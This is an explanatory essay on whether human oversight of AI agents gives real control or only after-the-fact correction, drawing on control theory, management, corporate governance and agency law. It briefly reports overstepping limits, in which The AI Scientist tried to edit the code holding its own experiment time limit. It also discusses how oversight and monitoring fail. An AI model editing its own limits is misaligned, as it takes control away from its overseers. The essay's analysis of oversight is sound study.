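# Whether human oversight of AI agents is control or only correction after the fact

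## What AI agents do and what their overseers do

Human oversight of AI agents means supervising them so that people notice and deal with their failures. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions on someone's behalf towards a goal it has been given, using tools such as email, files or a web browser. The person or organisation it acts for is the principal. The overseer is the human whose job is to watch the agent and intervene if needed. Often the two are the same person, but a firm may deploy an agent and have an employee oversee it. It is an open question whether oversight gives people control over an agent or only lets them correct it after something has gone wrong.

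### How an agent works

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh based partly on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, describes an agent as a large language model joined to an action layer. The model, a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text, interprets the user's goal and breaks it into steps. The action layer carries out the steps with software tools, stored memory and outside services.

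An agent might be asked to find an hour next week for a call with a funder. The model breaks this small job into steps. The action layer opens the calendar and returns two free slots, the model drafts an email offering both, and the action layer sends it. The funder replies that neither slot works. That reply goes back into the model as input, and the model makes another plan. This loop of plan, action and result continues until the agent finishes or asks a question, or somebody interrupts it.

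There is no agreed threshold for how much of this a system must do to count as an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a loose definition in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026): an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) deals with the more ambitious systems that make oversight hard, which plan procedures of many steps, split large goals into smaller ones and choose their actions in open-ended settings with little supervision.

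An ordinary program does what a programmer wrote, line by line, and when it does something unwanted the programmer can in principle find the line responsible. An agent's behaviour comes instead from training, which adjusts the numbers inside its model, billions of them in a large one, until the outputs are close to what the developers wanted. Plain-language instructions from the developer and then the user narrow that behaviour for a particular job, but they still leave the agent a good deal of choice in how to do it. Someone who relies on a seat belt delegates the task of keeping them safe, but the belt has no procedure to choose. Passi and Singh say that a user who leaves such choices to an agent also delegates discretion, meaning the judgment about which procedure to follow.

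One example comes from The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its testers had set a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, although the testers would have wanted it to make the experiments run faster. No programmer had written that step, which resulted from giving a trained model a goal and access to the code.

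This is why writers usually speak of influencing an agent rather than operating one. A principal who rewords an instruction changes what the agent is likely to do across many actions she will never see individually, whereas a driver who turns the wheel directly turns the car. Baum and colleagues, drawing on Sheridan's work on automation, describe this as a change from operator to supervisor. They say the principal still has causal influence because she shapes the conditions under which the agent acts.

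### Outputs that are actions

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it. An agent may already have deleted a file, made a payment or sent an email by mistake, and correcting the mistake means undoing the action. Some actions are much harder to undo than others. Restoring a file from a backup takes a minute, while cancelling a meeting takes a message to everyone who planned around it. Once a confidential document has reached the wrong person, the sender can't take it back.

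Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) made through the interface that other companies use to build on Claude, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is only partly reassuring, because Claude did the classifying and, for privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data to check it. Nearly half of the calls also came from software engineering, where most edits are easy to reverse. An agent used only for email would presumably have a far higher rate by the same standard.

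Mistakes also build on each other. An agent that starts with a wrong assumption about what the user wants, or misreads a file early on, may take twenty more steps that each make sense given the mistake. Passi and Singh point out that by the time the error shows, repairing it may be expensive or impossible.

### Before, during and after the run

A human can act before the agent runs, while it runs and afterwards. Passi and Singh call the corresponding practices steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. Baum and colleagues divide the agent's operation into nearly the same phases, which they call specification, action and inspection. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate monitoring, together with intervention when judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. By their definition, intervention includes correcting one output,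 halting a process, passing a decision to someone else, and retraining or redesigning the system.

People oversee an agent before a run mainly through advance constraints, which are limits, permissions or instructions that they can revise later. A user may block access to certain folders, set a budget or tell the agent to keep replies short. Some constraints work only if the model follows them. An agent without an account's password cannot use the account, but an agent that has the password could still use it after being told not to.

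Humans can oversee an agent during its run in two ways. An approval gate, usually called "human in the loop", prevents an action from taking effect until a human agrees. A veto, one form of what the literature calls "human on the loop", lets the agent act by default, but a human can stop or change an action before it takes effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts out with a gate on each action. Users can switch the gate off and interrupt the agent when they see something they dislike, which can prevent the next action but does not undo the last one.

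After-the-fact correction happens once the run is over and means reversing, repairing or learning from an action that has already taken effect. It depends on somebody finding the error in what can be a long record. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages about the question, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

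Reviewing what an agent has done can also help control what it does next. For example, an overseer can use what they learn from Monday's log to write Tuesday's instructions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which stops or changes a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people review behaviour over days or weeks and alter the system to prevent future harm. These changes come too late for the cases that prompted them.

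### A research-group leader's correspondence

Baum and colleagues give an everyday example that can test most claims about oversight. The leader of a research group has an agent to manage her professional correspondence. It sorts messages, answers the routine ones, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and forwards whatever needs her attention. Her correspondents include students, collaborators, journalists and administrators, and some of what they discuss is confidential.

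Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent handles 40 messages an hour, or 320 in an eight-hour day, and gets 1% of them wrong. That is about three errors a day. On a given day they might be a meeting in the wrong week, a brusque refusal to a student and an unpublished manuscript attached to a reply to a journalist. She can fix the calendar quickly. The student needs an apology, and the journalist already has the manuscript.

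Each of the four arrangements looks different here:

| Arrangement | In the correspondence example |
|---|---|
| Advance constraint | The agent may not send attachments outside the institute. |
| Approval gate | Every reply waits as a draft until she presses "send". |
| Veto | Every reply waits ten minutes and then goes out unless she stops it. |
| After-the-fact correction | She reads the sent folder in the evening and writes to anyone who received a wrong reply. |

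She does not know in advance which three messages are bad. Reading all 320 at a minute each would take five hours and twenty minutes, most of the working day the agent was supposed to save her. If she reads a random tenth instead, there is about a 73% chance that her sample contains none of the three. Baum and colleagues make the same point without figures, arguing that reviewing each action as it happens would turn the agent's work into a series of decisions she approves one by one and cancel the saving that made her delegate.

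The 1% figure does not count another kind of failure, which Baum and colleagues consider more serious. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a decent reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals fall mostly on them, and the group leader cares a good deal about supervising her students. She would object to this pattern if she saw it, but no single message was wrong, and she could read every refusal on its own without noticing the pattern.

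### The question in three parts

Oversight has become a practical question because agents now complete long tasks without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any human intervention, up from 23% in March. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise. The hours measure how long a person would need, and agents are usually quicker. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which rates task difficulty in the same way, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Researchers also divide their attention among agents, with more than two thirds of those at OpenAI averaging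 daily peaks of at least four running at once. People still intervene in many longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one intervention.

Companies and critics would agree that users can stop an AI agent, but they disagree about how much control this gives them. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the system asks permission before consequential actions and the user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task. Passi and Singh, who quote the announcement, reply that a pause button doesn't help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. Baum and colleagues think that a principal can keep substantive control without watching each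 action, provided she sets the terms beforehand and revises them based on what she finds.

Whether human oversight of AI agents is control depends partly on what control means. The group leader can forbid attachments, stop a reply she happens to notice and apologise for one she missed, but we still have to decide which of these powers, if any, give her control of her correspondence. Engineers, managers and lawyers used the word long before AI agents existed, and they may not all mean the same thing by it.

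Her agreement may count as control only if she has some minimum level of understanding, somewhere between pressing a button and knowing how the model works. She could press "send" on 320 drafts without reading them, and the gate would have worked as designed. She could also read each one carefully and still not know why the agent keeps turning students away.

Over time, she might begin by approving every reply, move to a ten-minute delay once the agent seems reliable, and end up reading a weekly summary. She can still change something at each stage, but whether she controls the agent or only corrects it after the fact may change, either gradually or at a particular step.

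## What control means in engineering

Engineers use "control" more strictly than other people do, and most of what they call control is correction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical definition from a 1990 textbook, in which the objective is to make some output behave in a desired way by manipulating some input. The output might be a room's temperature and the input the heater's fuel. Under this definition, the output can go wrong as long as something corrects it.

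### Open loops and feedback

*Introduction to Control Systems*, a textbook chapter, gives an electric toaster as its example of open-loop control. Somebody chooses a setting, the element heats for that long, and nothing measures how brown the bread gets. The toast comes out right if the setting happens to suit the slice. A heater that runs for twenty minutes every hour is also open-loop, so it keeps the room comfortable only in the weather its owner planned for.

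Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and an open window cools the room to 19. The thermostat measures 19, compares that with 20 and switches the heater on until the difference is gone. This is feedback, which means measuring a result, comparing it with the goal and adjusting the next action. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which summarises the first chapter of a control textbook, treats this loop of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept in control, and calls its product "a corrective action". The great advantage of feedback is that nobody has to foresee the disturbance, so the same loop can also handle a cold night, a room full of guests or a heater that has lost some of its power.

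The disadvantage is that a thermostat responds only to cold that is already in the room. It acts only when the temperature drifts from 20 degrees, so it has to let small errors happen in order to prevent large ones. Engineers can sometimes do better by measuring the disturbance itself, for instance with an outdoor sensor that turns up the heater before the cold gets through the walls. They call this feedforward. An approval gate is closer to feedforward, because the research-group leader reads a draft reply before it affects anyone. When she reads the sent folder in the evening, she is relying on feedback.

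A thermostat only makes corrections, yet engineers say it controls the temperature. So the fact that a person only corrects her AI agent does not by itself show that she lacks control over it. But her corrections are comparable to a thermostat's only if she has information about what went wrong, can act on it, and does so in time.

### What the lever reaches and what the sensors show

Around 1960 the Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kálmán gave engineers separate tests for controllability and observability. A system is controllable if the available inputs can steer it from any state to any other. It is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs.

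Take a house with two rooms, a perfectly insulated wall between them and a single heating and cooling unit in the first room. To keep things simple, suppose no heat escapes outdoors. Let a be the temperature of the first room, b that of the second, and u the change in temperature the unit produces in one step:

a(t+1) = a(t) + u(t)

b(t+1) = b(t)

The owner can use u to bring a to any value she likes, but no choice of u will change b, because neither u nor a appears in the second equation. The house therefore fails the controllability test, even though she fully controls its only input.

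Now suppose she opens a door, and at each step the air mixes a little:

a(t+1) = 0.9a(t) + 0.1b(t) + u(t)

b(t+1) = 0.9b(t) + 0.1a(t)

The lever now affects b through a, so the house is controllable. This means only that some sequence of inputs reaches the target temperatures, and it may be a sequence nobody would want to use. If both rooms are at 18 degrees and she wants the second at 20 two steps later, with the first still at 18, she has to heat the first room to 38 degrees and then cool it back down. She also cannot keep the rooms at 18 and 20, because their temperatures converge while the door is open.

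Observability, which concerns what can be inferred from measurements, depends on the door in the same way. A thermometer in the first room gives no information about the second when the door is shut. Once it is open, someone who knows the equations can work out b from how a changes.

The group leader's correspondence can fail either test. Once the journalist has the unpublished manuscript, the group leader may know exactly what happened, but no instruction to the agent will bring it back. She could change the refusals that fall mostly on her students with a one-sentence instruction, but only if she noticed the pattern. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared this second kind of failure to locomotor ataxia. Patients with this disease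 may have sound muscles, but they cannot stand up because their bodies give them no information about their position. Wiener thought this could be as great a deprivation as paralysis, and that a person with the power to stop a machine might likewise lack the information to know when to stop it.

Manheim and Homewood (2025) write in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. This conflates Kálmán's two tests, controllability and observability, since whether inputs can steer a system does not depend on whether anyone can observe its state. In practice, though, an overseer needs both.

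### Feedback within a run and between runs

Someone who finds the toast burnt can turn the dial down for the next slice. This is also feedback, and it works well over many slices, but because it acts between runs, it can't save the burnt one. To change the result of a run, feedback has to arrive during that run, while the result can still change.

Wiener made a similar distinction in chess. During a game, a player follows some policy and responds to each move. Between games, the player can study the records of many past games, including other people's, to find out which policies have tended to win. This may improve every later game, but it does not change the result of a game already lost.

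Banking has both kinds of feedback. Manheim and Homewood note that banks sometimes discover a fraudulent transfer after it has gone through but early enough to reverse it. That is feedback within a run, although the error had already happened. When nobody can reverse the failure, they think reviewing it can still give managers a reason to reduce risks beforehand, help the firm avoid repeating it, and warn other firms. They reserve the word "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's use, so they count such review as oversight rather than control.

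An engineer could reply that a loop between runs does control the proportion of slices that burn. Whether the group leader has control then depends on which quantity she cares about. Revising her instructions from each day's log may control the number of brusque replies the agent sends in a month quite well, but it gives her no control over whether this manuscript reaches this journalist.

### What delay does to correction

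Late corrections can also make things worse. Suppose x is the number of meetings a week that the agent accepts beyond what the group leader wants. Each week she changes her instructions in proportion to the surplus she sees, but her figures are d weeks old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Here k is the strength of the correction, and k = 1 means she removes the whole surplus shown in her figures. The first case is a single surplus meeting, with no errors before it and no new ones afterwards.

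| Delay | Surplus meetings, week by week |
|---|---|
| d = 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, ... |
| d = 1 | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, ... |
| d = 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 3, 0, −4, −7, ... |

If her figures are current, one correction removes the error, but if they are a week old, the error keeps returning. Her first correction brings the surplus to zero, but the next figures still show the surplus from before that correction, so she takes off another meeting and the agent accepts one too few. Then she overcorrects in the other direction, and the cycle repeats every six weeks. With figures two weeks old, each swing is larger than the one before. By week 14 the agent is accepting seven meetings too few, although the only original error was one extra meeting.

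Both FBSwiki and *Introduction to Control Systems* warn that feedback can make a system unstable, and this is about the simplest case. She can avoid instability by correcting more gently. With a delay of one week, the error dies out if k is below 1, and with two weeks it dies out if k is below about 0.62. At k = 0.2 and a delay of two weeks, the sequence runs 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.24, 0.12, 0.04 and then stays close to zero. But she needs five weeks to remove 60% of an error that she could have removed entirely in one week with current figures. An overseer who works from old reports must therefore accept either large swings or slow correction.

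### Time to notice, time to harm

The meetings example allows her to keep trying. Many errors do their damage once, and then the correction has to arrive before the damage does:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

When this condition isn't met, Manheim and Homewood call it a speed mismatch. For a human overseer, they count the time needed to understand what is happening as well as the time to react.

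The time to harm depends on the kind of error. Suppose the group leader reads the sent folder at six every evening. A meeting booked for the wrong week does no harm until somebody turns up, so she has days to correct it. A brusque refusal hurts when the student reads it, which might be in five minutes or tomorrow morning. She cannot recall the manuscript once the agent sends it. Her evening check is therefore feedback within the run for her calendar and feedback between runs for her attachments. Asking only whether she controls the agent misses this difference.

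A veto can fail the condition too. If each reply waits ten minutes and she looks at the queue once every half hour, only about a third of the replies are still waiting when she looks. The rest are sent before she can stop them. She could look more often, or make the replies wait longer than the half hour between checks, say 45 minutes. That delay hardly matters for a letter of thanks, but a message about a meeting that starts in half an hour would go out after the meeting had begun.

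Some processes are too fast for a human to supervise. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injection in a car. Engineers leave the work to an automatic controller and set its limits in advance. To do this without a human watching, they need a formal description of every relevant system and of every situation in which the limits have to apply.

Wiener's paper warned about machines that are fast in this way but that nobody can describe as completely. He disputed the belief, common at the time, that people can always interfere with a machine because they build it and put everything into it. His main evidence was a checkers program that adjusted how it weighed positions by going back over past games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener accepted that people might always be able to understand such a machine eventually, but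 they might do so long after it had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. He compared this to a driver who sees the danger and brakes, but too late to avoid hitting a wall.

Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is not especially fast, but the owner learns about his market too slowly to stop it in time. Wiener said that the same problems arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster.

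Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too quickly and irreversibly for anyone to intervene, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He offered no measurements and no way to become sure. Engineers adopted feedback because they often can't choose the right setting beforehand, and his advice amounts to going back to the open loop, where everything depends on that choice.

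### Counting what correction catches

When nobody has a better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. They do not define the terms further, but a natural reading is that coverage is the share of errors that occur in work someone reviews, detection is the share of those errors the reviewer recognises, and remediation is the share of recognised errors that someone then repairs.

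Suppose the group leader reads half of her agent's replies, chosen at random, recognises 60% of the errors in them and manages to repair 80% of what she finds. Then

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24

The agent makes about three errors a day, or a hundred in about six working weeks. Fifty of them are in replies she reads. She notices 30 of those 50 and repairs 24 of those 30. Each of these three rates seems respectable by itself, but together they leave 76 of the hundred errors uncorrected.

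The smallest factor gives the most room for improvement:

| Change | Share of errors repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Coverage from 50% to 100% | 48% |
| Detection from 60% to 100% | 40% |
| Remediation from 80% to 100% | 30% |

Simply reading more may not help her, however. At a minute a reply, half of the day's 320 already take her two hours and forty minutes. If she reads all of them and her attention suffers so much that she recognises only 30% of the errors, the product is 1 × 0.3 × 0.8, which is 0.24 again, for twice the work. She would do better to choose which replies she reads. Coverage is a share of errors rather than of replies, so if most of the errors are in refusals and in messages with attachments, reading those first could raise coverage without taking more of her time.

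A second reader might improve detection. If that person also recognises 60% of the errors, independently of the first, the two together recognise 84% and the product rises to about 0.34. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review helps when reviewers are merely fallible, but not when they lack the understanding needed to find a certain type of failure. For example, ten people who each read the refusals one by one may all miss what is happening to the students.

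The product also gives every error equal weight. Suppose 99 of the hundred errors each do one unit of harm and the hundredth, the leaked manuscript, does 500. If she repairs 24 ordinary errors and misses the leak, she repairs 24% of the errors but 4% of the harm. A rule that stopped only the leak would prevent 1% of the errors and 83% of the harm. With evening review, remediation for the leak is close to zero, so better coverage and detection would barely reduce its harm.

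She therefore needs a separate product for each kind of error, listed with the harm that error causes. Manheim and Homewood similarly want firms to specify, for each combination of risk and oversight method, how fast a failure happens, how severe it is and how easily people can detect it.

### How many responses an overseer has

An overseer who notices every error in time may still lack a suitable response. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described this limit in his law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different states something can take. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a control system with a larger variety of actions can compensate for a larger variety of disturbances.

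Suppose eight kinds of problem can come up and the overseer can only allow an action or stop it. The letters stand for outcomes.

| Problem | If she allows | If she stops | Her choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Allow | A |
| 2 | B | A | Stop | A |
| 3 | C | D | Allow | C |
| 4 | D | C | Stop | C |
| 5 | E | F | Allow | E |
| 6 | F | E | Stop | E |
| 7 | G | H | Allow | G |
| 8 | H | G | Stop | G |

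She ends up with four different outcomes, and no other set of choices gives fewer. Each letter appears only once in each column, so she can reach each outcome from at most two of the eight problems, and covering all eight takes at least four outcomes. If A is the only outcome she wants, she gets it for two of the eight problems. To get it every time, she would need at least eight responses.

The proof assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, meaning that the same response to two different problems always leads to different results. An off switch is useful exactly when this strong assumption is false. If stopping a bad reply always leads to the same harmless outcome, "stop" is enough however many kinds of bad reply there are. But a student who hears nothing may miss a deadline, a funder may give the slot to somebody else, and a journalist may publish without her comment. When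 silence has different consequences in different cases, the law applies again, and she needs to be able to rewrite a reply, forward it or ask a question.

Principia Cybernetica Web makes room for this with an extra term. If V stands for variety on a logarithmic scale, D for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses and E for the outcomes that matter, then

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where K is buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances without an active response. In base-2 logarithms, eight problems count as 3 and two responses as 1, which leaves 2, or four outcomes. If K is 1, perhaps because colleagues ring up to check when they get a strange invitation, the minimum falls to two. For the same reason, the page rejects the popular version of the law, which holds that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium has only two actions,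 moving about more at random or less, and it still finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

Chin and colleagues add that variety has to be available in time, since a thermostat that measures the room once a year will not keep it warm, however powerful the heater. They also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in operation. For example, a heater's owner may have configured it never to run at full power. Similarly, the group leader could in principle rewrite every draft from scratch, but with 320 drafts a day she will mostly press "send" or "delete".

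### A known system and a measurable goal

All of these models assume that somebody knows roughly how the system responds. That knowledge need not be exact, and FBSwiki lists robustness to uncertainty among the main benefits of feedback. The owner of a thermostat does not have to know how well the walls hold heat, but she does have to know that the heater warms the room. If a correction has the opposite of its intended effect, the equation for delay becomes x(t+1) = x(t) + x(t), and the error doubles at each step (1, 2, 4, 8) even with no delay.

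Unlike a heater, an instruction in plain language can do this. Suppose the group leader tells her agent to spend less effort on unimportant requests so that students get more attention. If the agent classes students' short-notice messages as unimportant, they will get less attention. She can't calculate k for a sentence, and she may not even know whether it is positive. Under Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, and she is unlikely to meet that standard.

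Manheim and Homewood go further and say that designing controls to limit failures will be impossible if the context changes or nothing constrains the scope of action. This is too strong as a claim about feedback, since thermostats routinely handle changes of context. The claim is more convincing for limits fixed in advance, because someone has to anticipate the situations in which they should apply.

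Unlike heaters, agents can also violate the assumptions behind these control models. Control diagrams draw the controller and the thing it controls as separate boxes, but The AI Scientist acted on its controller when it tried to edit the code that held its own time limit, as if a heater had rewired its thermostat. Learning from past runs assumes that the next run will resemble the last. Wiener noticed that this assumption fails for a machine that learns, since tricks that beat it at an earlier stage may stop working. Similarly, when a provider replaces the model behind an agent, last month's logs may no longer help the principal predict what the agent will do.

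The other assumption is that somebody can measure the goal. Chin and colleagues contrast keeping an office within two degrees of 20 with goals such as making good art or producing new scientific insight, where it is hard to tell whether one is making progress at all. The owner of the bottle factory could presumably have counted his bottles, but supervising students well is hard to measure, like making good art. The group leader could count meetings with students instead, but a feedback loop might then hold that number at her target while the agent books every meeting for five minutes.

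Engineers can usually choose problems in which the lever, the sensor and the goal are clear. Chin and colleagues think engineers' definitions of control suit a nuclear power plant but are too narrow for a school teacher or a political party, because both can be in control without any physical means of intervention. People in charge of other people have never been able to describe them with equations, so they had to work out what control meant without any.

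## What control means in management and law

Managers are often responsible for work that they neither do nor watch, and they call this control too. Anthony (1964), in *Framework for Analysis*, defined management control as the process of assuring that an organisation obtains resources and uses them effectively and efficiently to meet its objectives. He separated it from technical control, which covers activities where somebody can calculate roughly the best use of resources. In his example, a firm that knows the demand for an item, the cost of making and storing it, and the loss from an unfilled order can work out how many to keep in stock, and reasonable people will agree with the answer. A thermostat would also count as technical control. Many decisions in management control cannot be calculated this way, so somebody has to use judgment.

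Management control works through other people's decisions. Anthony wrote that its purpose is to encourage managers to act in the company's interest, and he counted persuading, inspiring and criticising among its activities. Even a budget is partly a psychological tool, so he asked how tight it can be before it frustrates managers and how loose it can be before they become complacent.

Anthony also described how such a system goes wrong. If a division can raise its own reported profits by doing something that lowers the whole company's profits, the system is at fault, even though every manager has followed it. The research-group leader's agent may have the same problem. If she has told it to protect her time and it turns students away to do so, Anthony would presumably blame her instructions.

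Instructing an AI agent that replies to students is closer to management control than to technical control, because the person instructing it cannot calculate the best reply and has to rely on the agent's choices. But a manager may behave differently in March because they expect an appraisal in December, whereas the agent has no bonus or career to consider. Criticism will usually change its later replies only if the person adds it to the agent's instructions or stored memory.

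### Directors who oversee but do not control

Researchers who study company boards have used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" loosely. Cullen and Brennan, in *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight* (2017), collected earlier definitions and found that some treated the words as interchangeable. One definition limited monitoring to observation, while another included making sure somebody takes corrective action. The broadest definition of control came from Herman, who in 1981 called it the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe or terminate action, directly or by influencing whoever decides. He also described a stricter "literal control", which means making the key decisions, and a "power to constrain", such as a veto over appointments. The group leader's ten-minute veto gives her the power to constrain, but not literal control if the agent makes most of the decisions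 that matter.

Cullen and Brennan turned to these definitions after interviewing 21 directors of investment funds in Ireland. A fund's promoter, the financial company that creates it, designs the product, selects the directors and in practice picks the firms that run it. The fund usually has no employees. When the promoter decides to merge or close a fund, the decision goes to the board to be ratified. None of the directors used the word "control" for their own role, and one said, "It's not realistic to call it control." The researchers concluded that these boards can only oversee, while the promoter controls and monitors.

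Cullen and Brennan studied one unusual type of board, so Manheim and Homewood overgeneralize when they cite the study as showing that boards cannot do all three. Cullen and Brennan think the result may extend to other boards with legal responsibility but little power, such as those of subsidiaries and state-owned companies, but they did not test this.

They proposed separating the terms by how closely someone observes and whether that person can act:

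| | No direct action | Direct action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | Monitoring | Control |
| Indirect observation | Oversight | Shareholder activism |

In this scheme, the group leader has control if she reads the agent's replies herself and can stop them or rewrite its instructions. If her university's computing department runs the agent and sends her a monthly report, she has only oversight, because she has to ask the department for any change. If she stops using the agent because of the report, she is acting like an investor who withdraws money from a fund.

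The line between monitoring and oversight is the weaker part of the scheme. Cullen and Brennan accept that the two blur in practice, but they found no such blurring around control, so the power to act is the better test of control. If a firm names an employee to oversee its AI agent, but the employee cannot change the agent's permissions or switch it off, that employee resembles a fund director. Cullen and Brennan warn that investors may neglect their own part in governance because they assume the board is doing the job. Such an overseer could mislead a firm's customers in the same way.

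### Correction as one kind of control

Auditors and security specialists use "controls" to mean measures that reduce a risk, and commonly sort them into preventive, detective and corrective controls. Requiring a second signature on payments is a preventive control. Comparing a firm's records with its bank statement is a detective control, because it reveals a wrong payment without stopping or recovering it. Recovering the money is a corrective control, as is restoring lost files from a backup.

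In this vocabulary, correction after the fact is a type of control. The group leader's ban on attachments is a preventive control, her evening reading is a detective control, and her apology to a student is a corrective control. Under Manheim and Homewood's narrower definition, the apology would not be control.

But a firm can have a control without being in control. It may have a good procedure for recovering wrong payments and still make hundreds of them. Auditors also have to ask whether a control works for the risk in question. An apology, for example, does not retrieve an unpublished manuscript from a journalist. Detective controls achieve nothing unless somebody responds to what they reveal.

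Regulators arrange the same functions in a sequence. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) compared the EU's AI Act with rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services in the UK. All four regimes expect organisations to identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, and then correct failures and improve the safeguards. Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous AI weakens this feedback loop, because supervision after the fact becomes ineffective at managing risk when people cannot foresee or readily control what a system will do.

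### The right to give instructions along the way

In the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, such as employees, brokers and lawyers, a person can control an agent without doing anything. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the standard US definition. Agency is a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and "subject to the principal's control". The agent also owes the principal a fiduciary's loyalty, which means being legally bound to put the principal's interests first.

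The principal has this control because they can give interim instructions, meaning instructions during the work as well as at the start. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes it as an ongoing power or right. Justia's *CACI No. 3705. Existence of “Agency” Relationship Disputed*, a California jury instruction with notes, quotes *Malloy v. Fong* (1951), in which the court held that the right only has to exist, and that nobody need exercise it or actually supervise the work.

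The same right separates an agent from an independent contractor. Under *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, an agent is subject to another person's control, or right to control, over "the manner and means" of the work. An independent contractor is not subject to that control or right to control, under the companion instruction, *4.14 Independent Contractor*. Suppose the group leader employs a human assistant and hires a translation bureau. At noon she can tell the assistant to answer students first and to telephone instead of writing. She can give the bureau a text and a deadline and reject a bad translation, but she cannot tell it how to organise the work.

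The difference affects who pays when something goes wrong. People who hire an independent contractor are generally not liable to others for what the contractor does, except for certain duties that the law does not let them delegate. This may be why courts look at whether an employer has the right to control the work rather than whether it uses that right. If only active supervision counted, an employer could escape liability by not supervising. The boundary is less clear than these instructions suggest, however. For example, the Colorado Judicial Branch lists employer and independent contractor as one type of agency relationship.

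In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure could not defend it in court as agents of the state, partly because they "answer to no one" and decided for themselves what to argue. The state lacked control over them because it had no means of instructing them.

The other case is closer to software. Customers of the travel site Priceline could name a price for a hotel room, along with the dates, the area and a minimum star rating. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get a room for less, and it kept the difference without telling the customer. Some customers sued, arguing that Priceline, as their agent, owed them loyalty. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com, Inc* (2013, FindLaw), the appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim. DeMott explains that once customers had submitted a bid, they had no authority over how Priceline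 would obtain the room. Their bids limited Priceline's choices in advance, but agency law does not count that as control. The court added that the transaction was almost instantaneous, so "there is no 'interim'" in which to give an instruction.

### The correspondence agent under this test

An AI agent cannot be an agent under the Restatement's definition, which requires two persons who both agree to the arrangement. The test can still help sort the ways the group leader might supervise an AI agent.

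If she can only ban attachments before the agent starts and cannot reach it afterwards, she is like Priceline's customers. Her rule limits what the agent may do but does not give her control in the legal sense. If she can add an instruction at any time, she passes the legal test, whether replies need her approval, wait ten minutes, or go out at once. Under *Malloy v. Fong*, she would pass even if she never used that power.

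Whether she controls the agent depends largely on whether the job is a single reply or the whole engagement. The agent may answer a message in two seconds, which leaves no more time for interim instructions than Priceline's search did. But its work for her lasts months, and she can instruct it many times along the way. The court in Priceline looked at single purchases because customers made single purchases. For continuing work like hers, the whole engagement seems the better comparison. On that view, she would control the agent even though she could not stop the reply that leaks the manuscript. Lawyers can accept that result because their test helps decide who is legally responsible for an act, not whether anyone could have prevented it.

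The comparison is weakest where the law relies on the agent's duties. According to DeMott, a human agent must interpret instructions as he reasonably believes the principal would want when he acts. If the group leader told her assistant in January to refuse all invitations, and in June she is invited to speak at the conference she has always wanted to address, he ought to see that the instruction may no longer reflect her wishes. This duty makes her right of control valuable even when she does not use it, because the assistant has to keep her wishes in mind while she is silent. Software owes no such duty. It may have learned to behave as if it did, but whether it responds to a new instruction then depends on its training and design.

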